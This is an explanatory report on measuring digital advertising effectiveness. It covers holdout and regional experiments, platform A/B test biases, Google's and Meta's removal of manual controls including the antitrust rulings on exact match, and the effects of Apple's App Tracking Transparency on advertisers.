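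A geographic test withholds advertising from whole regions. Suppose a larger retailer stops advertising in some randomly chosen regions for a month. Sales in the other regions rise from 1,000 to 1,100, or 10 percent, because the weather is good. Sales in the regions without advertising rise from 900 to 945. A 10 percent rise would have taken them to 990, so the advertising would have produced an estimated 45 more sales. If advertising in those regions would have cost $4,500, each incremental sale would have cost $100.

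The retailer can run this test with its own sales records, so it doesn't have to trust the platform's count or track anyone from an advertisement to a purchase. But there are far fewer regions than people, so a local festival or a rival's new shop can easily distort the result.

Both kinds of test require a business to stop advertising to people who might have bought. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that most firms don't or can't use experiments to measure advertising and rely on ordinary business records instead.

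### eBay turns off its search advertisements

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes some of the best-known tests of search advertising, run by the online marketplace eBay. In one, eBay stopped buying advertisements on searches for its own name on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google. About 99.5 percent of the lost clicks came back through unpaid search results, and the advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

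eBay randomly selected roughly 30 percent of US regional markets and, for about 60 days, turned off its Google advertisements there for searches that didn't include its name. The advertisements won purchases from new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway, and the average return was about minus 63 percent.

eBay was already famous, so many people knew where to go without an advertisement. A little-known boot shop may depend on advertising much more for searches such as "waterproof walking boots". The result for eBay's own name probably carries over better, since those searchers already know the shop, although a rival might buy the top position if the shop gives it up.

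The difference between eBay's frequent and infrequent customers also shows why a test result is hard to turn into an instruction. In the example, one sale in five is incremental and each sale earns $50, so the owner should pay at most $10 per reported sale. If she lowered her target CPA to $10, the software would probably meet it by dropping the expensive sales and keeping the cheap ones, such as those from searches for the shop's name, and the cheap ones may be the least incremental. Excluding those searches, or assigning a lower value to sales to existing customers, would make more sense.

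### Estimates without an experiment

A business that hasn't run an experiment might try to build a comparison group afterwards from people who didn't see the advertisement but otherwise resemble those who did. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this approach using 663 large advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.3 million people.

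The experiments supplied the right answers. The researchers then tried to reach the same answers without the control groups, using only data on the test groups. In the median experiment, 77 percent of people in the test group had seen the advertisement. The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's predictions of how likely that user was to act.

They tried matching and double machine learning. Matching sorts people by their predicted chance of seeing the advertisement, then compares viewers with non-viewers who had a similar chance. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the advertisement and who will buy, then looks for any remaining connection between the two. The table gives the median lift, the percentage increase caused by the advertising.

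| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If advertising lifts purchases by 5 percent, 100 of every 105 purchases would have happened without it. The better of the two methods gave a median lift for purchases that was almost five times too high.

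The problem arises because Facebook's software shows advertisements to people it predicts will respond, and those people were already more likely to buy. To correct for this, researchers would need a record of the data the software used in each auction, which Gordon and colleagues explain that platforms typically don't keep. Advertisers have far less data than Gordon and colleagues had. The researchers' methods also did worse for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the business, where a high count of reported sales is most likely to mislead.

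The finding casts doubt on figures that overstate advertising's effect, and it is more persuasive because one of the three authors worked at Meta. However, all the experiments predate Advantage+ and came from large advertisers that chose to run tests, so they don't measure what share of an Advantage+ campaign's sales is incremental today.

Advertising on Meta can bring in customers who would not otherwise have bought. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022) describes experiments within the campaigns of hundreds of thousands of Meta advertisers and puts the median cost of gaining one such customer at $43.88. A shop that earns $50 on a first order would make a small profit at that cost. But half the estimates were higher, and a business can't tell from the median whether its own cost is above or below it.

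### When two campaigns reach different people

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which compare two advertisements or campaigns. The platform randomly assigns each person to one of the two, but its software still chooses which people in each group see their advertisement. Braun and Schwartz show that the less persuasive advertisement can win as a result.

Suppose the boot shop tests a picture of a dog against a picture of a mountain, and the software shows each to 1,000 people. The dog advertisement works better on both hikers and everyone else.

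| | Dog | Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Hikers who see it | 200 | 800 |
| Share of those hikers who buy | 5% | 4% |
| Other people who see it | 800 | 200 |
| Share of those other people who buy | 1% | 0.5% |
| Total sales | 18 | 33 |

The mountain picture got 33 sales and the other picture got 18 because the software showed the mountain mostly to hikers. If the owner puts a mountain in her shop window to sell boots because of these results, she will have chosen the wrong picture.

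Braun and Schwartz found this kind of uneven delivery when they tested 14 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2018, most of them for jobs with the City of Detroit. The audience was everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, excluding Canada. Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw advertisements for a domestic violence officer and 47.4 percent of those who saw advertisements for a patrol officer. The gap is small, but the researchers could check only a few characteristics, including gender, and the software may have divided people much more sharply by interests that Meta doesn't report.

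Burtch and colleagues used Meta's internal data to compare the groups in each test on dozens of characteristics. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 Lift tests, 0.16 percent of the differences were that large, compared with 22 percent in 181,890 A/B tests. Four of the five researchers worked at Meta at least part-time.

They argue that uneven delivery in an A/B test is intentional and useful. An advertiser who wants to know which campaign will bring more sales should let the software choose each one's audience, as it will after the test. This is a good argument for someone choosing between Advantage+ and a manual campaign, since the software's choice of audience is a large part of what Advantage+ offers, but it doesn't help a shop owner who wants to know which picture to put in her window.

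The experimenter can reduce the problem by giving both versions identical settings and choosing the placements by hand. Very few advertisers do this. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest conditions, although those three, and 17 more found over a two-year period, showed no evidence of imbalance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on how comments under an advertisement affect behaviour, also used a setting that maximizes reach instead of engagement, so that the software would be less likely to favour particular people. These steps require turning off much of the automation, and a campaign loses its Advantage+ status if placements are chosen by hand.

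A/B tests have another weakness that matters more for judging Advantage+. According to Burtch and colleagues, the tests count attributed sales and can't show which campaign led to more sales than there would have been without advertising. Giving each campaign a control group that sees no ads fixes this.

### What the platforms' percentages compare

Meta's 12 percent figure for Advantage+ shopping campaigns came from 15 A/B tests that compared them with advertisers' usual campaigns. *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022) doesn't mention a group that saw neither kind of campaign, and it doesn't describe the advertisers in the tests or how much the results varied.

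Suppose the $20,000 campaign with 1,000 reported sales is business as usual, and an Advantage+ campaign has 1,136 reported sales for the same money. Its cost per reported sale is $17.60, or 12 percent lower. If it reached more people who were about to buy anyway, only 160 of its sales might be incremental, and each would cost $125 instead of $100. It could equally have reached more new customers and lowered the cost per incremental sale by more than 12 percent, and the published figure would be the same.

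In January 2025, Meta used a larger figure to justify removing detailed targeting exclusions, which let advertisers rule people out by interest, behaviour or demographic group. Alston and Hakobyan (2025), in *Removal of Detailed Targeting Exclusions*, reported that the median cost per conversion was 22.6 percent lower without the exclusions, but gave no sample size. Engage Web's *Meta makes questionable audience targeting change for ads* reports that the test lasted three months.

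Jon Loomer's *Do We Need Detailed Targeting Exclusions?* quotes Meta's claim that a "statistical simulation framework" gave "100% statistical confidence" in the result. No test on a sample can give exactly 100 percent, so Meta presumably rounded. Statistical confidence concerns whether chance could explain the result, not whether a cheaper conversion is as valuable as the one it replaced. The kitchen-fitting company might exclude renters because they fill in forms but never buy kitchens. Without the exclusion, its cost per form could fall by 22.6 percent while its cost per customer rises.

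Microsoft Advertising says that advertisers using its version of Performance Max see an average 8 percent increase in "incremental conversions", a term that normally means conversions the advertising caused. The only source it gives is internal data from September 2024 to September 2025, and it doesn't describe a control group. The figure could come from a holdout test, or it could mean only that accounts recorded more conversions after adding Performance Max.

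An increase in conversions also has to be weighed against any increase in budget. If an advertiser spends $10,000 and gets 500 conversions, then adds $1,500 of Performance Max and gets 540, conversions have risen by 8 percent, but the extra 40 cost $37.50 each, compared with $20 before. Microsoft also says that advertisers who put more of their budget into the product see larger gains. As with the high returns in Optmyzr's study, that could be because advertisers who get good results spend more on the product.

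Some claims are about measures other than sales. A Meta spokesperson told Marketing Brew that changes to Andromeda in the third quarter of 2025 had improved "ads quality" on Facebook by 14 percent, a figure that a shop can't convert into orders.

Meta has published at least one comparison that uses the right measure. *LOMA Korea* describes a haircare brand that compared giving 70 percent of its budget to Advantage+ shopping campaigns with giving 70 percent to its usual conversion campaigns. Meta reports that the cost per conversion lift, meaning the cost of each additional conversion found by a Lift test, was 68 percent lower with more Advantage+. But Meta picked this single client for a success story. Publishing the same measure for every advertiser that ran such a comparison, including those for which Advantage+ did worse, would be far more informative. Meta can run tests on that scale,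 since the 3,204 Lift tests all took place within about three months.

People outside the platforms have their own interests. Companies that sell holdout tests and statistical models get more business when advertisers distrust platform reports, and agencies sell the work that automation replaces. Daniel Johnson, founding partner of the agency We Scale Startups, told Marketing Brew that he treats Meta's numbers as a guide to direction, not as exact figures. He said, without giving numbers, that he has seen gains from some of Meta's automation but that its creative tools do worse in his regular experiments than the outside systems he uses. An outside test of Performance Max or Advantage+ deserves the same scrutiny as Meta's 12 percent, starting with how the tester formed the groups and who paid for the test.

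### The allegation about Shops ads

A reported return can also be wrong because of what the platform counts as revenue. Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleged that the company had inflated the ROAS of Shops ads, which promote products in shops on Facebook and Instagram. According to PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* (2025), he filed his complaint with the Central London Employment Tribunal on August 20, 2025, six months after Meta dismissed him. AdNews' *Meta accused of inflating ‘Shops Ads’ metric* (2025) describes the complaint as part of an unfair dismissal case.

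Purkayastha alleges that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue, and that its data scientists found in early 2024 that this had raised reported ROAS by 17 to 19 percent. If a customer pays $100 for boots and $18 for shipping and tax, and the advertising costs $50, ROAS is 2 without the extra charges and 2.36 with them. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Latest Whistleblower Report; It’s QVC, But A Nightmare Dystopia* (2025) reports that Meta's other advertising products leave out these charges, as do Google and Amazon. If the allegation is true, an advertiser comparing Shops ads with an ordinary Meta campaign would have seen a higher ROAS for Shops ads even when the two performed equally well. According to the complaint, Shops ads did no better than ordinary campaigns once the charges were removed.

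He also alleges that Meta subsidized the bids for Shops ads without telling advertisers. TipRanks' *Former Employee Accuses Meta of Misleading Advertisers* reports his claim that Zuckerberg approved $160 million for free placements during testing. Such a subsidy would let an ad win auctions the advertiser hadn't fully paid for, so its return would look better than the advertiser could expect once the subsidy ended.

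Meta rejected the allegations and said "we have full confidence in our performance review processes", according to Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’*. That quotation seems to be about Purkayastha's dismissal, not how Meta calculated ROAS. TipRanks reported that a judge thought his case could have merit but declined to let him keep his job while it continued, and that a full hearing would follow.

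## Manual controls that the platforms removed

An advertiser who doubts a platform's figures can go back to choosing her own keywords, audiences and placements only if the platform still allows it. Google and Meta have moved advertisers towards automation by removing settings, converting or closing older campaigns, and switching features on by default. Google also used to give Performance Max priority over one type of manual campaign.

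| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a setting | 2014: advertisers can no longer opt out of looser keyword matching | January 2025: advertisers can no longer exclude people by interest, behaviour or demographic group |
| Converting or closing old campaigns | 2022: Smart Shopping and Local campaigns become Performance Max | October 2025 to July 2026: Meta phases out the older Advantage+ shopping and app campaigns |
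| Switching features on by default | 2026: Google starts upgrading Search campaigns to AI Max automatically | October 2025: up to 5 percent of the budget can go to each excluded placement |
| Favouring automated campaigns | Until late 2024: Performance Max takes priority over standard Shopping | Some media buyers fear a penalty for opting out, which Meta denies |

An owner can't restore a setting that the platform has removed, although she can sometimes get a similar result with more work. Defaults are less restrictive because she can usually change them once she finds them.

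### Keywords that match more searches

Much of what we know about the settings Google removed comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case brought by the Justice Department and nearly every state. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes how Google loosened exact match, a setting that had limited an advertisement to searches for its keyword or minor variations of it.

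| Year | Change to exact match | What "walking boots" might then match |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google adds plurals, misspellings and abbreviations | "walkng boots" |
| 2014 | Google removes the opt-out | The same searches, even if the owner objects |
| 2017 | Google ignores word order and minor words | "boots for walking" |
| 2018 | Google adds synonyms and implied words | "hiking boots" |

When Google took the first step by including misspellings, many advertisers opted out, including Amazon. Together they accounted for about a quarter of Google's ad revenue. Google acknowledged in an internal document that ending the opt-out would take control away from advertisers.

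Google defended the change as a convenience. One of its executives, Jerry Dischler, testified that guessing what people will type was an undue burden for advertisers with millions of products. That's a fair point about misspellings, which few shops would want to list by hand, but it's less convincing for some of the looser matches. In a Google chart of another match type, the keyword "kids clothing" also matched "tj maxx kidswear", a search for one retailer's range.

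Looser matching also puts more advertisers into each auction, which tends to raise prices. Suppose the boot shop bids $3 for "wide walking boots" in a simple second-price auction, and its only rival bids $1. The shop pays $1. If looser matching brings in a seller of ordinary boots who bids $2, the shop pays $2 for the same click.

### Searches missing from the reports

Since 2014, advertisers who want to avoid a particular search have had to add it as a negative keyword, so they first have to know that they are paying for it. Google's search query reports, introduced in 2007, listed every search that led to at least one click on their ads.

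In autumn 2020, Google changed its reports to show only searches that produced at least 50 impressions a day linked to browser cookies. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of keywords it couldn't see rose from about 5 percent to 20 percent. If the boot shop paid $1.50 each for 20 clicks a month from people looking for "walking boots for dolls", it could lose $30 a month without learning which words to exclude.

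Google said the change protected privacy. The court was suspicious of that explanation in its 2024 opinion, partly because Google employees had doubted it. One pointed out that he could search for anybody's social security number, so even a search containing sensitive information needn't identify the person who made it. Google also didn't tell advertisers what the new threshold was.

The court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements sold alongside it, through contracts that made Google the default search engine on browsers and phones. The court treated the looser matching and less detailed reports as effects of the monopoly. It called them "arguably small changes" but thought they showed that Google could disregard advertisers' wishes without losing their business.

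### What the court refused and what it ordered

A year later, the Justice Department and the states asked the court to order both changes undone. The judge refused in the remedies ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

The judge agreed that restoring a true exact match would fit the harm. But more than a decade had passed since 2014, and the plaintiffs called nobody from the advertising industry, apart from an expert witness, Kinshuk Jerath, to discuss whether advertisers still needed it. Jerath said the option still had a role and "would be useful for advertisers". The judge considered this a "thin reed" and declined to order a product change without persuasive evidence that it would help competition.

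The plaintiffs asked for far more query data than Google had removed in 2020. They wanted 18 months of figures for each time a text ad was shown, even if nobody clicked it, plus "any other metric necessary" to judge performance. Google already supplied all but one of the listed measures as totals across clicks. The judge expected the open-ended request for other metrics to cause endless disputes over what Google had to hand over.

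He also doubted that the data would increase competition. Paul Vallez of Skai, which sells software for managing search advertising, testified that more detail could help advertisers move money between search engines, but he didn't claim that it would change the market much. The court had already found that advertisers tend to divide their spending according to each search engine's market share, so an advertiser who finds searches that perform poorly on Google may just exclude them and leave her Bing budget unchanged.

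This reasoning is persuasive against the broad request. A narrower order could have restored only the old rule that one click was enough for a search to appear in the report. The boot shop would then at least have a list of the searches it paid for. The judge's discussion of the reports doesn't consider such an order.

The judge did order Google to disclose material changes to its auctions for search text advertisements, where the evidence of harm was much stronger. Google had often raised prices by 5 to 15 percent at a time, and it introduced increases gradually so that they would look like ordinary fluctuations. Its own research found that advertisers mostly blamed the increases on themselves, their competitors or the season. Secrecy had helped Google earn monopoly profits, and disclosure would make that harder. The judge saw no comparable justification for the exact-match and query-data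 remedies.

Disclosure is also limited to important changes, because the judge thought reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year. He asked for rules to identify the important ones, such as those expected to raise a typical advertiser's prices by more than some percentage. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report these changes to the plaintiffs and a technical committee. For each change, Google must either show that it has told the public or explain why it doesn't need to. Experiments are exempt, but changes that result from them are not. The judgment left the types of change and the frequency of reports to a later proposal.

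Google's expert, Mark Israel, argued that disclosure wouldn't affect how advertisers bid, because they adapt by experimenting or using automated bidding. The US Department of Justice quoted his testimony in its slides and replied that advertisers do base bidding choices on the auction's rules.

An owner who leaves bidding to software still chooses its target. In the earlier example with three sales, a reserve price raised the cost of the first from $1 to $3 and eliminated the owner's profit at a ROAS target of 2. If she learns of the change and raises her target to 2.5, the software buys only the first two sales, for $7, and she makes a $3 profit. She might notice the fall in ROAS without disclosure, but she could easily attribute it to a slow month.

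### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google is contesting both the monopoly ruling and the order to supply rivals with data and search results (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). The two sides jointly requested oral argument as soon as December 9 (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026).

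A ban on revenue sharing wouldn't by itself bring back exact match. If Google overturns the monopoly ruling, advertisers will probably also lose the disclosure order. Even without a reversal, they may have to wait for the remedies. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that at a hearing on October 30, the trial judge expressed concern that preparations were dragging on.

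### Automated bidding as a substitute for exact match

Google's vice president of product for search ads testified that automated bidding largely removes the need for exact match. The argument is that advertisers needn't exclude poor searches if the software bids very little for them. If a click from "walking boots" is worth $3 to a shop and a click from "boot repair" is worth 6 cents, software that bids half of each click's value offers $1.50 for the first and 3 cents for the second. It will rarely win the second, so the shop loses little by being eligible for it.

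Advertisers like automated bidding. The 2024 opinion cites a Google record on auction-time bidding, which adjusts bids during each auction, in the company's cross-platform campaign management tool. About 80 percent of advertisers adopted it, and return on investment rose by 15 to 30 percent. The alternative was to update bids a few times a day, so the figures suggest that faster bidding helps. They don't compare exact match with looser matching under the same bidding system.

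Google removed the opt-out in 2014, about two years before auction-time bidding came to its main advertising tool, so automated bidding is a poor explanation for the original removal. It may still be a good reason not to restore exact match now.

The argument works best for obviously irrelevant searches and less well when the software overvalues a search, as it can with searches for the shop's own name. An exact-match keyword such as "waterproof walking boots" would keep that campaign away from those searches. The software may also have too little data to predict the value of rare searches, which the owner may be able to judge better. For example, she knows before anyone clicks that "boots for dolls" won't sell any of her boots.

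Looser matching can reduce profit even when the software predicts every sale correctly. In the three-sale example before the price rise, suppose exact match reaches only the first two sales and looser matching adds the third, which costs $8 in advertising. The owner's profit falls from $5 to $2, though her average return still meets her target. Automated bidding also doesn't remove the extra rivals in each auction.

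The Justice Department argued that matching and bidding are different because matching selects the searches and bidding sets the price. It added in its slides that precise matching lets advertisers use their own bids instead of Google's. When a keyword covers only searches worth about $3 a click, the advertiser can set a sensible bid by hand. If the keyword also covers searches worth 60 cents, any single bid will be too low for some or too high for others, and software that can vary its bid has a large advantage. So looser matching creates some of the need for automated bidding.

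A fair test would randomly divide an audience between true exact match and looser matching, with the same budget and bidding software, and compare each group with people who saw no advertisements. Advertisers can't run this test on Google because Google no longer offers true exact match.

### Old campaigns that become new ones

In 2022, Google converted Smart Shopping and Local campaigns to Performance Max. Smart Shopping campaigns advertised products across several Google channels, and Local campaigns promoted physical shops. Both were already heavily automated, so advertisers lost fewer manual settings than they would have by switching from an ordinary Search campaign. But the conversion expanded the places where Google could spend their budgets. For example, Performance Max includes text advertisements on Google Search, which Smart Shopping didn't.

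AI Max brings similar automation to ordinary Search campaigns. Google introduced it in May 2025 as optional features that can match ads to searches beyond the owner's keywords, adapt the ads' text and choose a landing page. By 2026, Google was extending it to shopping and travel, according to Digiday's *As Google's ad tech case nears its end*. Robert Webster of TAU Marketing Solutions told Digiday that Google had also started upgrading Search campaigns to AI Max automatically. He said the controls still existed but were "getting harder to use and harder to see".

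An owner who left Performance Max to choose her own searches may find software choosing some of them again if AI Max is running in her Search campaign. She can still switch it off if she notices. Webster calls the upgrades an increase in the "Google Tax", but he gave no figures for their effect on costs, so we can't tell whether advertisers pay more for each sale.

Meta closed its older Advantage+ shopping and app campaigns in stages, according to PPC Land. From October 8, 2025, advertisers using the newest version of Meta's programming interface couldn't create them, though existing ones kept running. Meta extended the block to every version by May 19, 2026. It also said it would pause any remaining campaigns when it released the next version, which came out on July 29. Like Google's 2022 conversions, this change mostly replaced one automated product with another.

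The older campaigns let an advertiser cap the share of spending that went to existing customers, a useful control that Meta said had no equivalent in the new structure. The boot shop can come close with the two ad sets described earlier, but the owner has to adjust the limit by hand when her budget changes. With a 20 percent cap, raising her budget from $100 to $200 a day would have automatically raised the limit for past customers from $20 to $40.

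### Exclusions that become preferences on Meta

Meta has steadily reduced what advertisers can exclude. On January 21, 2025, it removed detailed targeting exclusions, citing a lower median cost per conversion without them. The kitchen-fitting company could no longer exclude people Meta had identified as likely renters based on their interests or behaviour. It could still upload a list of renters who had already filled in its form and exclude them, but this would not exclude any other renters.

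On October 16 that year, Meta began allowing limited spending on excluded placements, which Social Media Today described as a compromise. PPC Land reports that, by default, up to 5 percent of the budget could go to each excluded placement. If the boot shop excludes four placements and has a budget of $100 a day, up to $20 a day could still go to them. This spending can reveal that the owner was wrong about a placement, but an advertiser who excluded it to protect her brand wanted no ads there at all.

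In August 2026, some advertisers reported that the placement control had disappeared from Ads Manager. Its replacement, value rules, can lower a bid by at most 90 percent. A $2 bid could only fall to 20 cents, which might still win a placement where space is cheap. Meta justifies the change by saying that automatic placements cut the cost per action by 11.7 percent on average, but this is Meta's own figure and doesn't measure brand safety.

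Meta has made it easier for advertisers to keep Advantage+ creative turned off. Since March 2026, it has saved an advertiser's opt-out and applied it to future campaigns, its spokesperson told Marketing Brew. Previously, the features could turn back on by default in a new campaign.

### Whether automated campaigns get better treatment

Until late 2024, when a Performance Max campaign and a standard Shopping campaign in the same account advertised the same product, Google gave Performance Max priority. Suppose the boot shop had a Shopping campaign with bids set by hand, then added Performance Max for the same boots. Performance Max would normally enter the auction, even if the Shopping campaign's advertisement would have ranked higher. Google now enters the higher-ranking advertisement.

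The old rule applied only between the shop's own campaigns, so it gave the shop no advantage over other sellers, but it could make automation look better than it was. Performance Max would take sales that the manual Shopping campaign used to get, and an owner comparing the two reports might conclude that the Shopping campaign had stopped working. To protect that campaign, she had to keep those boots out of Performance Max.

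Hayley Owen of Deutsch feared that Meta imposes a hidden penalty on advertisers who opt out of automation, which Meta denies. But Meta also told Marketing Brew that too many manual controls can switch a campaign to "Advantage+ off", a label meant to show that some benefits of automation may be reduced. A media buyer could reasonably read that as a warning.

Opting out can also raise the cost per sale without any penalty, since a shop that excludes a placement loses any cheap sales there.

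Under Meta's 2025 rules, a campaign kept its Advantage+ status if the advertiser excluded a placement for the whole account instead of within the campaign. An agency could use this rule to separate the two explanations by randomly assigning similar client accounts to one method or the other, with the 5 percent allowance switched off and everything else kept the same. Both groups could then buy the same ad space, so a consistent difference in cost would suggest that the status itself was the cause.

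## Apple's tracking limits and the turn to modelled advertising

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, so platforms such as Google and Meta could no longer see many of the purchases that followed their advertisements, and they now estimate some of those purchases instead. One explanation for the growth of automated campaigns is that a platform can make these estimates from many advertisers' data, which a single advertiser doesn't have.

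### How an iPhone linked an advertisement to a sale

Since 2012, Apple has given each iPhone an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a code that any app could once read by default. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, explain its use with the example of a Nike shoe:

1. Someone sees the shoe advertised on Instagram, and Meta records that her phone's IDFA saw the advertisement.
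2. She taps the advertisement, goes to Nike's app and buys the shoe.
3. Nike's app reads the same IDFA and sends it to Meta with a record of the purchase.
4. Meta finds the matching code and credits the advertisement with the sale.

Meta could then report the sale to Nike and use it to learn what kind of person buys the shoe.

Apple's permission system, App Tracking Transparency (ATT), requires an app that wants to track someone to show Apple's standard question, with the buttons "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Unless the person chooses "Allow", the app receives a string of zeros instead of the IDFA, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*. Meta's app and Nike's app each need permission, so a refusal in either one breaks the link between them.

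Early figures put the share of people who agreed at 11 to 15 percent. Rijo also cites research by Kraft and colleagues, who estimated that the share of US users whom apps could track fell from 72.6 to 17.9 percent. Agreement has since recovered to an average of 38 percent in early 2026, according to figures from the measurement firm Adjust in PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). If 38 percent of people agreed in each app and their answers were unrelated, only about 14 percent would agree in both. (In practice, someone who allows one app to track her is probably more likely to allow another.)

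### Delayed counts, server records and estimates

For app advertisements, Apple supplies its own reports through SKAdNetwork and its successor, AdAttributionKit. A games company might use the code 5 for new players who spend more than $10. Apple then reports how many players with that code came from each campaign, but not who they were, as *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) describes. Apple calls the code a "conversion value", although it needn't be a sum of money. The reports arrive late and leave out detail when the numbers are small enough to threaten someone's privacy, so software that adjusts bids every few minutes can't learn quickly from them.

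An advertiser can also send purchase records from its own server. If a record includes the customer's email address, the platform can look for an account with the same address, as it does with an uploaded customer list. Apple tells developers that they still need permission to link data from an app with another company's data this way, even if they scramble the address first. But Apple can't erase an email address on a shop's server the way it can replace an IDFA with zeros, so it relies more on developers to obey this part of the rule.

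Platforms estimate many of the purchases they still can't match. After ATT, Meta introduced Aggregated Event Measurement, which used "modeled" conversions in place of recorded ones for people who had refused tracking.

Suppose 1,000 iPhone users click on the boot shop's advertisement. Of these, 200 allow tracking, and 6 of those 200, or 3 percent, buy boots. If the platform assumes that the other 800 buy at the same rate, it adds 24 estimated sales and reports 30. A real model would also use any available data about the 800, such as their country and the time of day. But if people who refuse tracking actually buy at 2 percent, they make only 16 purchases, and the report is 8 sales too high.

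Even a perfect estimate would only restore the old count of attributed sales, incremental or not.

### Pooling data from many shops

The boot shop's owner could do the same arithmetic herself, but six sales are too few for a good estimate. The true rate could plausibly be from 1.1 to 6.4 percent, which would mean 9 to 51 missing sales. A platform with data from 500 similar shops would have about 3,000 sales from 100,000 people who allowed tracking. It could estimate the average rate at 2.9 to 3.1 percent, or 23 to 25 missing sales for a typical shop. The boot shop may not be typical, but the platform can start from the average and adjust as the shop's sales come in.

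Platforms can also pool data to choose who sees an advertisement. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* describes the basic method. When one person buys a pair of shoes, Facebook's software classifies someone else as similar and shows them the advertisement. Even if Meta can trace few of the boot shop's buyers, it can learn from people who bought outdoor clothing elsewhere.

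By contrast, an owner who manages her audiences by hand needs a reliable count for each one. If she splits her six traceable sales between hikers, dog walkers and postal workers, she has about two from each group, too few to tell which group is worth more money. This makes it more attractive to put everyone in one campaign and let the software choose. Aridor and colleagues also note that Meta changed its recommended set-up and targeting for any campaign that included iPhone users because of Aggregated Event Measurement, which is fairly direct evidence that ATT affected how advertisers ran their campaigns.

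Pooling data across shops reduces random error, but it can't correct a mistake that affects every shop. If people who refuse tracking buy less often at all of them, data from 100,000 people who allowed it will produce a precise but wrong answer. A regional test avoids this problem because it needs only the shop's own sales records.

### What the lost data cost advertisers

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) measured the value to advertisers of offsite data, which records what people do outside Meta's own services. A randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compared advertisements that Meta aimed at likely buyers, using offsite data, with advertisements aimed at people likely to click, without using that data.

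With offsite data, the median cost of gaining a customer who would not otherwise have bought was $38.16. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate that the median loss in effectiveness without this data would raise the cost to $49.93, an increase of 31 percent (37 percent in their 2022 version), and that small advertisers would lose the most. At these median costs, the profit on a new customer would fall from $11.84 to $0.07 for the boot shop, which earns $50 on a sale before advertising.

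One of the four researchers worked at Meta, which benefits from evidence that tracking data is valuable. The experiment also probably overstates the effect of ATT, as Aridor and colleagues point out. After April 2021, Meta kept aiming advertisements at likely buyers, using fewer recorded purchases and more estimates, rather than switching all advertisers to targeting people likely to click.

Aridor and colleagues studied the effects of the real change using advertising data from more than 2,000 businesses. They compared each business's Meta campaigns that aimed for sales with its campaigns that aimed for clicks. The sales campaigns relied on data from outside Meta, so ATT should have hurt them more. Their cost per recorded sale rose by about half, but some of that increase came from sales that Meta could no longer track. The researchers therefore looked at clicks, which Meta recorded as before.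 Relative to the click campaigns, the sales campaigns' click-through rate fell by 0.52 percentage points from a baseline of 1.4 percent, a drop of 37 percent.

They then compared the revenue of 1,801 online retailers in the year before ATT and the 18 months after it. Retailers that depended more on Meta lost 39 percent of their revenue relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 54 percent. The published version, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2025), puts the loss at 8 to 40 percent, depending on the method.

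The lower part of that range seems more believable. Half the retailers got no more than about 1 percent of their revenue from visits directly from Facebook or Instagram, and the study classed the other half as dependent on Meta. A retailer that gets 4 percent of its revenue this way can't lose 39 percent because of worse Meta advertising, unless the records miss most of what that advertising contributes. They probably miss some, because they credit only the last site a customer came from. But pandemic restrictions were also easing in 2021, which may have hurt some small online shops more than other retailers.

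A smaller set of 222 shops gives clearer evidence of how the losses happened, because the researchers could see both their advertising spending and their orders. Among shops that spent an above-average share of their advertising budget on Meta, orders from new customers fell by 28.5 percent relative to the other shops, while orders from existing customers showed no statistically clear change. We would expect this pattern if Meta had become worse at finding new buyers.

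The platforms lost revenue too. Snap, which owns Snapchat, blamed Apple's changes when it missed its revenue forecast for the third quarter of 2021. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, told investors that the changes would reduce the company's revenue that year by about $10 billion. Meta opposed ATT, and outsiders couldn't check its forecast.

### The European cases against Apple

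Associations of publishers and advertisers complained to European competition authorities that Apple treated other companies' apps worse than its own. Other apps had to show a prompt with a warning hand and the word "track". Apple didn't ask people about its own advertising until September 2021, and then it asked about "personalized ads". Publishers also often had to ask twice, once to comply with privacy law and once for Apple's rules.

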